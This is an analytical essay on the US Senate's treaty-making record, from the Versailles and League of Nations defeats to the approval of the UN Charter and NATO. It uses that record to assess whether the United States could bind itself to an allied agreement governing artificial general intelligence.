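# What the US Senate's record on treaties suggests about an allied agreement on AGI

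## How the United States binds itself, and what counts as a limit on sovereignty

The United States Constitution lets a president bind the country to a treaty only when two thirds of the senators present agree. Several ambitious agreements that presidents signed fell short of two thirds, and others never came to a vote. This record bears on whether the United States could promise its allies a binding say over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as people. An allied AGI compact would be a binding agreement that gives US allies a share in governing a US-led AGI project and in its gains.

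The evidence has to come from older agreements about war, weapons, trade and the sea. Interpreting it requires some knowledge of procedure, because a treaty can fail at several points, most of them out of public view, and a president who lacks the Senate votes can commit the country in other ways.

### From negotiation to ratification

Under international law, any binding agreement between states is a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Treaties and Other International Agreements* (2001) explains that in the United States the word covers only agreements that go through "advice and consent", the Senate's approval under Article II of the Constitution.

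The president negotiates treaties. The framers seem to have expected the Senate, which then had 26 members, to advise the president during the talks. George Washington tried this in August 1789, when he went to the Senate chamber to discuss treaties with the Southern Indians. The visit went badly, and presidents since then have mostly brought senators a finished text. The Supreme Court now treats negotiation as the president's exclusive power, according to Mulligan's *International Law and Agreements* (2023). Some presidents still consult senators during negotiations. Jimmy Carter's administration spoke to at least 70 of them in the final phase of the Panama Canal talks.

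Signing a treaty ends the negotiations but does not yet bind the United States. For that, the president must send the text to the Senate with a message asking for its consent. The president may wait years to do this, or never do it. The Senate then refers the treaty, whatever its subject, to the Committee on Foreign Relations.

The committee can report the treaty to the full Senate favourably, unfavourably or without a recommendation, or it can do nothing. The Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) notes that treaties, unlike bills, do not lapse at the end of a two-year Congress. An unreported treaty stays with the committee. If the committee reported a treaty but the Senate did not finish considering it, the treaty goes back to the committee to be reported again. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main international code on how treaties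 work, reached the Senate in November 1971, and half a century later the United States had still not ratified it.

If the committee reports a treaty, the majority leader decides whether to bring it to the floor. Senators can debate it at length unless they vote to limit debate. They can amend the treaty itself, but they usually agree to skip that stage and go straight to the resolution of ratification, which is the text the Senate votes on. Senators can attach conditions to the resolution by a simple majority, but the final vote on it requires two thirds.

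The president ratifies treaties, although newspapers often credit the Senate. Ratification formally binds the country. The president signs an instrument of ratification, which is then exchanged with the other party or deposited with an agreed custodian. A president who dislikes the Senate's conditions can decline to ratify, and foreign governments can also refuse those conditions. Income tax treaties with Thailand and Brazil from the 1960s received the Senate's consent but never entered into force because one side or the other found the reservations unacceptable.

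### The arithmetic, and why most failed treaties get no vote

When all 100 senators vote, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 senators can defeat it. This blocking third could come from just 17 states. The number of votes needed depends on attendance. A treaty with 66 supporters and 34 opponents fails, but if one opponent is absent, it passes because 66 of 99 is exactly two thirds. An absent supporter makes passage harder.

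A treaty's supporters face a second danger because attaching conditions takes fewer votes than approving the treaty. A bare majority can add a reservation that the other countries will not accept, which may end the agreement as surely as a defeat in the Senate.

The Senate rarely defeats treaties outright. After rejecting the Treaty of Versailles in 1920, it definitively rejected only three others in the rest of the century, by the Congressional Research Service's count: a treaty with Turkey, a waterway treaty with Canada, and one on joining the Permanent Court of International Justice. It voted down a few others, including the nuclear test ban treaty in 1999, but kept them technically alive through a motion to reconsider.

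Far more often, a treaty without enough support sits in committee. A majority leader who counts fewer than 67 votes has little reason to hold a vote, since a public defeat embarrasses the negotiators, makes the country look divided and damages relations with the other parties. Floor time is also scarce. Hathaway, an international lawyer, and co-authors observed around the start of 2019 that most recent treaties had passed by unanimous consent, which avoids a long debate but which any single senator can block. In practice, a minor treaty that won't get floor time therefore needs closer to 100 votes than 67.

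The roll calls are a poor sample. They leave out treaties that leaders kept from a vote, and those that presidents never sent or never negotiated because they expected to lose. Counting only formal rejections would make the Senate look much more permissive than it is.

### Consent with conditions

The Senate has long made its consent to treaties conditional. In 1795 it approved the Jay Treaty with Great Britain on condition that an article on trade with the West Indies be suspended, and Britain accepted. Senators now attach conditions called reservations, understandings and declarations. The Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) gives examples of each.

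A reservation changes what the United States owes under a treaty without changing the treaty's text. The Senate approved a treaty restricting incendiary weapons, for example, but reserved a right to use them where that would reduce civilian casualties. An understanding states how the United States interprets a term. One specifies that "armed conflict" in a convention on nuclear terrorism does not include riots. A declaration expresses the Senate's views on policy or on the treaty's status in American law. The Senate can also impose procedural conditions, such as requiring the president to certify certain facts before ratifying.

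One common reservation, especially relevant to any plan to give allies a say, exempts the United States from articles that send disputes to an international tribunal.

Other countries may accept a reservation, object to it or stay silent, and a year's silence normally counts as acceptance. An objection usually only stops the affected provisions from applying between the two countries concerned. But where performance of the entire treaty is essential to its purpose, every party must accept the reservation before it takes effect. A compact among a few close allies could well fall under this stricter rule, in which case senators could not use reservations to remove much from it without reopening negotiations.

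Many treaties also need a law from Congress before they have full effect at home. A self-executing provision becomes domestic law as soon as the treaty enters into force. A non-self-executing provision binds the United States towards other countries, but American courts cannot enforce it until Congress passes a statute. If Congress never does, the obligation remains and the United States may be in breach of the treaty.

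Money is the clearest case. Lower courts have held that a treaty cannot by itself draw funds from the Treasury, because the Constitution gives that power to Congress. The House of Representatives, which has no vote on treaties, can use this as leverage. In 1869 it refused to fund Senate-approved treaties with Indian tribes, and two years later Congress ended treaty-making with the tribes.

### Three other routes

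A president can also bind the country by executive agreement, an international agreement that does not go to the Senate for advice and consent. American law distinguishes these agreements from treaties, although international law does not. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Treaties and International Agreements* (2020) cautions that the boundaries between the American categories are not always clear.

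A congressional-executive agreement needs a simple majority in each house. Congress can authorise the president in advance to make agreements of a certain kind, or it can approve a finished text. The Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023) also describes "report-and-wait" laws, under which the executive must send Congress a proposed agreement before it takes effect. Some let the agreement proceed unless Congress passes a resolution against it, while others require a vote in favour. The method dates from 1792, when Congress let the Postmaster General make arrangements with foreign post offices, and was later used for the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA). It can also succeed after a treaty has failed. The Senate rejected the waterway treaty with Canada, but Congress eventually approved the St. Lawrence Seaway by legislation.

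The advantage is smaller than it appears. The House must also agree, and most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate unless Congress has agreed to an expedited procedure.

Mulligan describes a dispute among legal scholars over whether this route can replace the treaty for every purpose. Louis Henkin thought it could, while John Yoo argued that treaties are still required for matters outside Congress's listed powers, including military alliances and arms control. Courts have not settled the point, and a federal appeals court dismissed a challenge to NAFTA as a political question. Practice gives Yoo some support, since presidents have usually sent defence pacts and arms control agreements to the Senate. But a 1961 law allows the executive to accept militarily significant limits on American forces either by treaty or under further legislation. The Senate has declared that it will consider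 such limits only as treaties, so a president who chose legislation would face a fight over the form of the agreement as well as its content.

A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional authority. Presidents have used such agreements to settle financial claims with foreign governments and, in 1973, to end American participation in the Vietnam War. The power is strongest on subjects the Constitution gives to the president alone, such as recognising a foreign government, and weakest where Congress has objected and the president's authority is doubtful. A sole executive agreement cannot appropriate money, and the limited case law suggests that it cannot override an earlier act of Congress.

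Finally, a political commitment is an international undertaking that is not legally binding. The Helsinki Accords of 1975, in which 35 countries made pledges on borders, human rights and cooperation, took this form. Breaking such a commitment has diplomatic consequences but violates no legal duty. Allies who want a binding say over AGI would be asking for more than a political commitment.

### How often presidents use each route

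Treaties were once the usual instrument. The Congressional Research Service's figures, which count agreements at signature, show how completely that changed.

| Period | Treaties | Executive agreements | Treaties as a share of both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1789–1839 | 60 | 27 | 69% |
| 1839–1889 | 215 | 238 | 47% |
| 1889–1939 | 524 | 917 | 36% |
| 1939–1989 | 702 | 11,698 | 6% |

For 1946 to 1999, the yearly figures add up to 912 treaties and 14,582 executive agreements, so treaties made up about 6 per cent of the 15,494 total. Much of the growth in executive agreements came from routine business with a growing number of countries. Of the agreements made from 1946 to 1972, 88.3 per cent rested at least partly on a statute and 5.5 per cent on the president's authority alone. The 94 per cent share of executive agreements is therefore not a measure of how often presidents evaded the Senate.

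It is rare for both houses of Congress to vote on a finished agreement. Hathaway and co-authors estimated that about 93 per cent of international agreements receive no approval from either chamber after negotiation, and that agreements both houses approve at that stage, such as NAFTA, are even rarer than treaties. The large number of executive agreements is therefore weak evidence that Congress would readily approve a major new one.

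According to the same article, the Senate approved an average of just over 15 treaties a year between 1930 and 1999. The table behind that figure counts treaties signed, so the true rate was probably somewhat lower. George W. Bush submitted well over 100 treaties in eight years, and the Senate approved most of them. Barack Obama submitted 38 in the eight years from 2009. The Senate approved 15 of those during his presidency and six more in the two years after it. Donald Trump had submitted one by the start of his third year. Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith (2020) write in *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* that the treaty process has long been on a path to obsolescence.

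Part of the decline may reflect lower demand, since the United States already has tax and extradition treaties with most of the countries it wants them with. But presidents kept making many executive agreements over the same years, which suggests the Senate is also a cause. The political scientist Jeffrey Peake blames domestic politics. *Treaties and Dysfunctional Diplomacy* (Goldsmith, Patja and Peake, 2023) discusses why executive agreements are not full substitutes for treaties. Roll Call's *The Senate's treaty oversight has atrophied just as it's needed most* (2022) cites Peake's earlier finding that most treaties sent to the Senate stalled without a vote. That finding fits the Obama years better than the Bush years.

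The procedure is still in use. The Senate had received Treaty Document 119-1, the first of the Congress that opened in January 2025, by the middle of that month. A treaty gets a document number when it reaches the Senate, regardless of its chances of approval.

### Five ways an agreement can limit discretion

Opponents of a treaty often say that it would limit American sovereignty, meaning the country's freedom to decide for itself. Every binding agreement does that in a loose sense. The objection is easier to assess once the kind of limit is clear, and most of the agreements that matter for an AGI compact contain one or more of five kinds.

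A *duty to act* commits the country to do something if a stated event occurs, such as defending an ally that is attacked. The burden comes later and depends on what others do. Senators have long insisted on a say in such commitments. In 1969 they passed a non-binding resolution stating that a promise to use armed forces on another country's behalf requires action by the legislature as well as the president.

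A *ban or ceiling* forbids an activity or caps it. Arms control treaties are the usual example. A country knows the limit in advance. How much the limit constrains the country depends on whether it wanted to do more than the limit allows. For example, a ceiling on weapons that the armed forces already plan to scrap constrains them little.

*Inspection* lets outsiders check what the country is doing. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, permitted surveillance flights over its members' territory. Inspection lets the United States keep control of its policy but exposes secrets, including those of private companies, and can burden firms that had no part in the negotiations.

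*Decisions by an outside body* pose a different problem, because the country agrees now to accept rulings whose content it cannot know. The risk depends largely on the voting rules. The International Boundary and Water Commission, which the United States shares with Mexico, can make decisions, but the United States approves each one and so keeps the final word. It has no such protection against a court or council that can outvote it. The Senate has resisted accepting such bodies, habitually opting out of tribunals and rejecting the Permanent Court of International Justice in 1935. A compact that gave allies a real vote over an AGI project would belong in this category.

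A *duty to share money or technology* involves the House when it requires spending, for the constitutional reasons already described. Sharing technology is harder to reverse, because a government can stop making payments but cannot take back knowledge that an ally has already learned. For nuclear technology, the law gives Congress a set period to review cooperation agreements before they take effect.

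## The League of Nations, rejected in 1919 and 1920

The Treaty of Versailles set the terms of peace with Germany after the First World War. Its first 26 articles were the Covenant, the charter of a new League of Nations meant to prevent another war. President Woodrow Wilson, a Democrat, headed the commission that drafted the Covenant, and he insisted on putting it in the treaty so that the Senate could not easily accept the peace terms without the League. The Senate voted on the treaty four times in 1919 and 1920, and it fell short of the required two thirds each time, although only about one senator in six opposed League membership whatever the terms.

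### What membership required

The League had an Assembly of all its members and a smaller Council, on which the United States would have had a seat as one of the main victors. In Article X, which Wilson considered the most important part of the Covenant, members promised to "respect and preserve as against external aggression" one another's territory and independence (U.S. State Department, *The Covenant of the League of Nations (Art. 1 to 26)*). If an attack occurred or was threatened, the Council would "advise" on how to keep the promise.

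Article X of the Covenant did not legally commit Congress to declare war. The Council could only advise, and its decisions generally needed the agreement of every member present, so an American representative could have blocked advice to fight. Article XVI dealt with members that went to war in breach of the Covenant, but the Council could still only recommend what forces each country should send.

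Still, a promise to preserve other countries' borders creates a moral obligation even if nobody can enforce it. A Congress that stayed out while a League member lost territory would have been accused of breaking America's word. William Borah, a Republican senator from Idaho, argued in Sunday Magazine's *If the Treaty is Rejected -- What Then?* (1919) for freedom from moral as well as legal obligations in Europe. In September 1921, after the Senate had voted, a League commission adopted the view that Article X created no duty to supply troops, according to a press cable headed *Article Ten*.

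Other parts of the Covenant were stricter. Article XVI required members to cut off trade and finance with an offending country immediately, without waiting for a Council decision. A country also could not use the unanimity rule to block a Council report on its own dispute. If the other members agreed on the report, they promised not to go to war with any party that followed it. The Council would also decide whether a dispute was purely domestic and so outside its authority. A member could leave on two years' notice, but only if it had met all its obligations.

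### The blocs in the Senate

The Senate had 96 members, so a treaty needed 64 votes at full attendance. Republicans held 49 seats and Democrats 47. Even a united Democratic party would have needed 17 Republican votes.

*Senate Moderates in the League of Nations Battle* (Margulies, 1990) counts 16 irreconcilables, who opposed the treaty in any form. Two of them were Democrats, which leaves about 45 Democrats on Wilson's side, most of them willing to accept the treaty without changes. Ten Republicans were mild reservationists, who would vote for the treaty if the Senate attached reservations clarifying US obligations. Most accounts call the remaining 25 Republicans strong reservationists. They followed Henry Cabot Lodge of Massachusetts, the Republican leader and chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, and wanted tighter limits.

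Margulies argues that eight of those 25 were "moderates" who stood between Lodge and the mild reservationists. If Wilson had added all eight moderates and all ten mild reservationists to his 45 Democrats, he would have had 63 votes, one short, and would still have needed a senator from Lodge's side.

These numbers are approximate. Bailey's *Woodrow Wilson Wouldn't Yield* counts about twenty strong reservationists, twelve mild ones and a dozen irreconcilables. Origins' *The Versailles Treaty Fight* includes some Democrats among the mild reservationists. But on any of these counts, the irreconcilables had fewer than the 33 votes needed to defeat the treaty alone. Bailey estimates that about four fifths of senators professed to favour it in some form.

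### The Lodge reservations

Lodge answered the Covenant with 14 reservations, and Austin Community College reproduces their November 1919 text. The reservation on Article X declared that the United States "assumes no obligation" to protect other countries' territory or independence unless Congress decided otherwise in a particular case. It also required a decision by Congress before American forces could fight under any other article of the treaty.

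Several other reservations moved decisions from the League to Washington. The United States alone would judge whether it had met its obligations before withdrawing. It alone would decide which questions were domestic, including immigration and tariffs, and interpret the Monroe Doctrine, its long-standing policy against European interference in the Americas. Congress would control most of the American contribution to the League's expenses. If the country accepted a limit on armaments, it could still exceed the limit when at war or under threat of invasion.

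Another reservation concerned voting. Britain's self-governing dominions had their own seats in the Assembly, and senators objected that the British Empire could cast several votes against America's one. Under the reservation, the United States would not be bound by any decision in which a member and its dominions had together cast more than one vote. A compact on AGI would raise a similar problem if allies could together outvote the United States.

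These changes had wide support. Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls, records votes of 59 to 36 for the reservation on domestic questions, 57 to 20 for the one on the British Empire's votes, and 56 to 26 for a revised reservation on Article X, adopted in March 1920. Each needed only a simple majority, but the vote on Article X exceeded two thirds, which is strong evidence that Wilson's version of the article could not have passed.

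The Senate's demands had limits. It voted 56 to 36 against reserving every question that the United States judged to affect its "honor and interest", according to Voteview. None of Lodge's reservations canceled the trade boycott in Article XVI, though one exempted dealings with citizens of the offending country who lived outside it. Senators who voted for the treaty with these reservations were therefore accepting some real constraint.

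### The votes

On 19 November 1919 the Senate voted first on the treaty with Lodge's reservations. Wilson had urged Democrats to reject this version, and most did, as did the irreconcilables. Senators then agreed by 63 to 30 to reconsider, according to Voteview. After several hours of bargaining, a second vote on the same version had nearly the same result. The Senate then voted on the treaty without reservations, which the reservationists and the irreconcilables both opposed.

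Public pressure brought the treaty back in 1920, and the Senate held its last vote on 19 March. The treaty now had 15 reservations. The new reservation expressed sympathy for Irish self-government.

| Vote | For | Against | Needed | Short by |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 19 November 1919, with reservations | 39 | 55 | 63 | 24 |
| 19 November 1919, with reservations, reconsidered | 41 | 51 | 62 | 21 |
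| 19 November 1919, without reservations | 38 | 53 | 61 | 23 |
| 19 March 1920, with revised reservations | 49 | 35 | 56 | 7 |

A newspaper report of the time, *Reject Peace Pact at Closing Session*, gives all three November results, and Voteview has the same figures for the last one. The March roll call is in the Congressional Record (1920). With 84 senators voting, the treaty needed 56 votes for a two-thirds majority and fell seven short.

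Absences did not cause the defeat. Twelve senators missed the March vote, and colleagues announced that eight of them would have voted for the treaty and four against. If all 96 senators had voted, the result would have been 57 to 39, again seven short of the 64 needed.

Of the 49 votes in favour, 21 came from Democrats who defied Wilson. Twenty-three Democrats and 12 Republicans voted no. If seven of those Democrats had voted yes, the Senate would have given its consent.

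### Why the treaty failed

Objections to the constraint itself explain much of why Wilson's version lost. Albert Cummins of Iowa, one of Margulies's moderates, favoured arbitration, wanted countries to delay going to war while an international body considered their dispute, and was even willing to protect France against Germany. But he called the Covenant "a league for invitation to war", because Article X would commit the United States to an open-ended promise to defend the borders of new and unstable states across central and eastern Europe that he thought might not last.

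In 1921 the Senate approved a separate treaty with Germany that kept the United States out of the Covenant. The League may therefore have been the obstacle, but party loyalty could also explain the result, because the president by then was a Republican, Warren Harding.

The constraint explains the March vote less well. The treaty with reservations contained no duty to fight, and most of the votes against it came from Democrats following Wilson, who thought it did too little. *Henry Cabot Lodge*, a biography on the U.S. Senate's website, says that the Article X reservation would have undermined the purpose of the Covenant. Bailey thinks most of the reservations were trivial or repeated existing protections. He points out that Wilson and Gilbert Hitchcock, the Democratic leader in the Senate, had privately worked out a set that differed only slightly from Lodge's. On the use of force, the Covenant's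 text supports Bailey, because the Council could only advise and Congress already controlled declarations of war. But the reservation did remove the promise itself, which Wilson believed would deter aggressors.

Partisanship made agreement harder. In October 1918 Wilson asked voters to elect a Democratic Congress, but they narrowly chose a Republican one. The new majority put Lodge in charge of the Foreign Relations Committee, which he packed with reservationists and irreconcilables. He then spent two weeks reading the 264-page treaty aloud. According to the Senate's biography, he wanted to force Democrats either to accept a Republican version or to take the blame for the treaty's defeat, and he was determined to keep Wilson from benefiting politically either way. Only one Republican, Porter McCumber of North Dakota, voted for the treaty without reservations.

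But 28 Republicans voted for the treaty in March, so the party was not simply trying to defeat it. Lodge had negotiated in secret with Democrats that winter, until Borah and other irreconcilables found out and threatened to replace him as leader. According to the biography, historians still disagree about how far he supported a league. The Republican majority probably mattered most because it gave Lodge control of the committee and the timetable. It did not by itself settle the wording of the reservations. Bailey argues that the mild reservationists could have joined the Democrats to replace Lodge's reservations with softer ones if Wilson had courted them.

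Wilson also took no senators to the peace talks in Paris. Only one of the other American delegates was a Republican, and he was a minor figure. Annenberg Classroom's *Article II* reports that this offended the Senate. Cummins had proposed sending a group of senators as observers. Thirty-nine Republican senators and senators-elect, more than enough to block the treaty, signed a statement in early March 1919 rejecting the League in its existing form.

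Wilson's response to that warning weakens the case that excluding senators from the delegation was a main cause of the rejection. He went back to Paris and obtained changes on withdrawal, the Monroe Doctrine and domestic questions. Cummins gave some of these changes qualified approval, but said that Article X was "just as objectionable as ever". Senators in the delegation might have made that clear sooner, and might have felt some responsibility for the result, but they probably could not have persuaded Wilson to give up Article X.

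Many historians stress Wilson's conduct in explaining the treaty's defeat. Bailey believes a few well-chosen compromises would have secured the Senate's approval. Origins holds that Wilson bore great responsibility for the outcome, because he let Democrats know before the March vote that he would not accept the treaty with Lodge's reservations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Senate Rejection of the Treaty of Versailles* also concludes that the treaty would probably have passed if Wilson had been willing to bargain.

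Wilson refused to bargain even before he fell ill. On 10 July 1919, the day he delivered the treaty, he said that the Senate "must take its medicine". In September he went on a speaking tour of more than 8,000 miles, after which he had a stroke that paralysed his left side. His wife and doctor shielded him from bad news, and illness made him less flexible. When Hitchcock suggested a concession, Wilson answered, "Let Lodge compromise!"

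He was also counting on voters to change senators' minds, but Iowa's example suggests this was a mistake. Crowds there welcomed him warmly, and William Kenyon, the state's other senator, admitted that most Iowans favoured the Covenant as it stood. Even so, Kenyon and Cummins both kept insisting on reservations.

Margulies's count is a reason not to blame the defeat entirely on Wilson, since a compromise with the middle groups alone would have left him at least one vote short. The two-thirds requirement and the party split are enough to explain the defeat in November 1919. By March 1920 the treaty was only seven votes short, and Wilson's instructions to his party are the most likely reason it did not gain them.

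Even those seven votes might not have brought the United States into the League. The president still had to ratify the treaty, and Bailey thinks Wilson would almost certainly have shelved it, so he considers the two-thirds rule of little relevance to the outcome. The other countries also had to accept the reservations. The November resolution required written acceptance from at least three of Britain, France, Italy and Japan, but in March the Senate agreed to treat silence as acceptance. Wilson expected the Allies to refuse, but Britain and France indicated that they would agree, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

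The UN Charter of 1945 and the North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 included safeguards for American discretion in their texts.

### Friendly partners and an optional court

An earlier treaty with Britain gives reason to doubt that senators would be more trusting of an AGI compact because it would be with allies. After the United States and Britain peacefully settled a dispute over Venezuela's border, they signed the Olney–Pauncefote Treaty in January 1897, which required them to take major disagreements to arbitration. President Grover Cleveland and his successor, William McKinley, both supported it, as did leading newspapers. Irish-Americans, angry at British rule in Ireland, led the opposition.

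The Senate amended the treaty until little remained. It exempted important subjects from arbitration and required a two-thirds vote of the Senate before any other dispute could go to the arbitrators. Even this version failed in May 1897, with 43 votes in favor and 26 against, three short of the 46 it needed. It failed despite good relations with Britain and the backing of two presidents from different parties. Senators were protecting their control over foreign commitments, and some distrusted Britain.

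In 1919, Wilson also agreed that the United States and Britain would defend France against another unprovoked German attack, to persuade France to give up its claim to the German Rhineland. This promise was much narrower than Article X and covered a country that even Cummins was willing to protect. The Senate set the agreement aside without a roll call, so there is no record of whether two thirds would have supported it.

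The Permanent Court of International Justice, known as the World Court, required less of its members than the League did. Under the Covenant it could decide only disputes that the parties chose to submit, although it could also give advisory opinions to the League. In January 1926 the Senate consented to joining with five reservations, but the court's existing members would not accept some of them. Negotiators produced a new agreement in 1929 to let the United States in. The Senate voted 52 to 36 in favor of it on 29 January 1935. With 88 senators voting, it needed 59, so it too failed by seven votes.

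## The UN Charter and the North Atlantic Treaty, approved in 1945 and 1949

The Senate approved the United Nations Charter by 89 votes to 2 on 28 July 1945, and the North Atlantic Treaty, which founded NATO, by 82 to 13 on 21 July 1949. Senators had divided in 1919 over how far the United States should promise in advance to act against aggressors, and both treaties raised that question again. But they left more of the decisions to the United States than the 1919 treaty had. The senators had also just lived through a second world war, and by 1949 most of them feared a third.

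### Senators at San Francisco

Congress began to commit itself during the war. In September 1943 the House voted 360 to 29 for a resolution by J. William Fulbright favouring American participation in an organisation to keep the peace. The Senate then debated its own resolution, which Tom Connally, the Texas Democrat who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, presented on the committee's behalf in *Declaratory of War and Peace Aims of the United States* (Connally, 1943). It called on the United States to help create an international authority through American "constitutional processes", and the final version specified that any treaty to do so would need two thirds of the Senate. The Senate passed it by 85 to 5. Neither resolution had legal force, but most senators had voted for the principle before diplomats had a treaty text to show them.

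Wilson had taken no senators to Paris, but the American delegation to the San Francisco conference, which wrote the Charter in the spring of 1945, included Connally and Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican senator from Michigan and former isolationist. It also included a House member from each party. According to Origins' *The Signing of the United Nations Charter*, Vandenberg and John Foster Dulles, a Republican adviser, were especially active on Latin American issues because they believed the Senate would insist on keeping American influence there.

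The Senate debated the Charter for less than a week. Allen Ellender of Louisiana told colleagues that he had received one letter from his state opposing it. The roll call in the Congressional Record (1945) lists five absent senators, of whom four supported the Charter and one opposed it, so full attendance would have made the result 93 to 3 instead of 89 to 2. The Southland Times' *Charter Ratified by U.S. Senate* (1945) counted 53 Democrats, 35 Republicans and one Progressive in favour. The Charter needed 61 of the 91 votes cast, so the Democrats needed only eight votes from outside their party.

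William Langer of North Dakota, one of the two Republicans who voted against the Charter, said it would perpetuate war and give an international body authority to send Americans to fight all over the world. He also objected to deciding the matter while 11 million servicemen and women were away.

### The Security Council veto

The Charter gave the main responsibility for peace to a Security Council of 11 members. Its important decisions needed seven votes, including those of all five permanent members: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Any one of the five could therefore block such a decision.

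Like the League's unanimity rule, the veto has an exception for a country's own disputes. A permanent member must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement of a dispute to which it is a party, but it can veto sanctions or military action even against itself. The veto also made it safer to give the Council more power than the League's had. UN members agreed to carry out the Council's decisions, including orders to cut off trade, but the United States could veto any such order.

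Smaller countries fought the veto at San Francisco, and the dispute nearly wrecked the conference, according to Origins. The great powers agreed that a veto could stop a decision but not a discussion. Both the Soviet Union and the United States insisted on the veto. Connally warned the smaller countries' delegates that without it there would be no Charter, and tore up his copy of the draft to make the point. The Senate never voted on a version without the veto, so the evidence that American entry depended on it comes from the conduct of the American delegates, two of whom had to win the votes in the Senate.

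The protection had two gaps, though neither lost the Charter many votes in the Senate. Other countries could outvote the United States on its dues, because the General Assembly, where every member has one vote, divides the UN's expenses by a two-thirds majority. The Charter also has no withdrawal clause.

### The forces that never came

Article 43 of the Charter came closest to what senators had feared in 1919. Members promised to make armed forces available to the Security Council, under agreements that each country would negotiate later and approve by its own constitutional processes. Ellender recalled Article 43 as the only part of the Charter that had provoked debate in the Senate.

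Some senators wanted the Senate to approve an American agreement as a treaty, as the Nelson Evening Mail's *Charter Ratified* (1945) reported, while Ellender and others preferred ordinary majorities in both houses. President Harry Truman settled the matter in a message from the Potsdam conference in Germany, dated the day before the vote, in which he promised to ask Congress to approve any such agreement by legislation. Scott Lucas of Illinois said this ruled out an executive agreement. In December 1945 Congress wrote the requirement into the law on American participation in the UN. The Senate passed that law by 65 to 7, according to *This Day In History*.

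No country ever signed an Article 43 agreement, because the permanent members could not agree on the size and make-up of the forces. The Charter therefore ended up requiring much less of the United States than its text allowed. This cannot explain why the Senate approved the Charter in July 1945, because senators then expected countries to sign the agreements.

### The World Court reservation of 1946

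The Charter created the International Court of Justice to replace the court that the Senate had refused to join in 1935. UN members belonged to the new court automatically, but it could hear a case only if the countries involved consented. A country could consent in advance to the court hearing its legal disputes with any other country that had done the same.

In 1946 the Foreign Relations Committee unanimously recommended accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, except in disputes "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of the United States". As *Connally Reservation Revisited and Hopefully Contained* explains, this exception would have changed nothing, because the court already had no authority over domestic matters and would have decided which matters were domestic. On the Senate floor Connally added the words "as determined by the United States",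 which let the United States end a case by declaring its subject domestic. The amended resolution passed 62 to 2, according to Wilcox in *The United States Accepts Compulsory Jurisdiction*.

Lodge had demanded the same right in 1919. Other countries could use it against the United States, because the court's rules let an opponent rely on any exception that the other side had claimed. A country the United States sued could therefore also call the dispute domestic. Dwight Eisenhower's administration later asked the Senate to drop Connally's words, but the Foreign Relations Committee voted 9 to 7 to postpone the question, as Time reported. In 1985, after Nicaragua had sued the United States, the executive branch ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. Glennon (1987), in *Constitutional Issues in Terminating U.S. Acceptance of Compulsory Jurisdiction*, thought that the decision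 was probably constitutional but that the administration should have consulted the Senate.

### How senators shaped Article 5

The Soviet veto soon made the Security Council useless for defending western Europe. In March 1948 Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a defence treaty in Brussels and sought American support. Truman was a Democrat, Republicans controlled the Senate, and a presidential election was months away. The State Department asked Vandenberg, now chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, to draft a resolution, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of the North Atlantic Treaty and Subsequent Accessions*.

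The Vandenberg Resolution advised the president to associate the United States "by constitutional process" with regional defence arrangements based on "self-help and mutual aid". The Council on Foreign Relations considers the words "constitutional process" critical because they assured senators that they would have the final say over any alliance. The Senate passed the resolution on 11 June 1948, by 64 votes to 6 according to the Council. The Soviet Union blockaded Berlin later that month, and work on the North Atlantic Treaty intensified.

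Senators already had a model they liked in the Rio Treaty of 1947, under which countries of the Americas agreed to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. Vandenberg and Connally had helped negotiate it, and at San Francisco they had fought for Charter language permitting such pacts, according to an American diplomat's account published by ADST, an archive of diplomats' memories.

The European governments wanted an explicit promise of military help. Dean Acheson, the new secretary of state, showed a draft to Connally and Vandenberg on 3 February 1949 and met them again two days later. They spent almost all of the second meeting on Article 5, the promise of mutual defence. Most of their other suggestions were minor, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. According to Acheson's record of the second meeting, the Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1949),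 Vandenberg wanted to delete the words "forthwith", "military" and "as may be necessary". An alternative draft left unclear who would decide what action was necessary, and he expected this to cause trouble in Congress. Connally feared the Senate would see the article as an automatic declaration of war. He argued that the United States should insist on safeguards because it was giving so much. Charles Bohlen, Acheson's adviser, agreed that the country was in one sense giving more than it would receive, but said the treaty would work only if all its members joined willingly.

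In the final text, an attack on one member in Europe or North America counts as an attack on all. Each member will then assist the country attacked by taking "forthwith" such action "as it deems necessary, including the use of armed force". The Europeans kept "forthwith" and the explicit mention of force. The words "it deems" settled Vandenberg's question by letting each government judge for itself what action was necessary.

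Two other articles of *The North Atlantic Treaty* (1949) protected national discretion. Article 11 requires members to carry out the treaty under their own constitutional processes, which let supporters say that Congress kept its power to declare war. Article 13 allows a member to leave on one year's notice once the treaty has been in force for 20 years. The treaty also created a council that can consider and recommend action but cannot order it.

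### The opposition in 1949

The Foreign Relations Committee held 16 days of hearings and endorsed the treaty 13 to 0. Two Republicans from outside the committee, Forrest Donnell of Missouri and Arthur Watkins of Utah, sat in and questioned witnesses about Congress's war powers. Acheson replied that the country would not automatically be at war if an ally were attacked, because only Congress could declare war.

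Robert Taft of Ohio, the most prominent opponent, was not a strict isolationist. In February he had supported a North Atlantic pact on the Rio model, according to Papers Past's *American Feeling*, a press dispatch from Washington. After the vote, he said in his *Speech on the North Atlantic Treaty*, reproduced by Teaching American History, that he would still favour warning Russia that an attack on western Europe meant war with the United States. A presidential declaration like the Monroe Doctrine could give that warning without binding the country by treaty.

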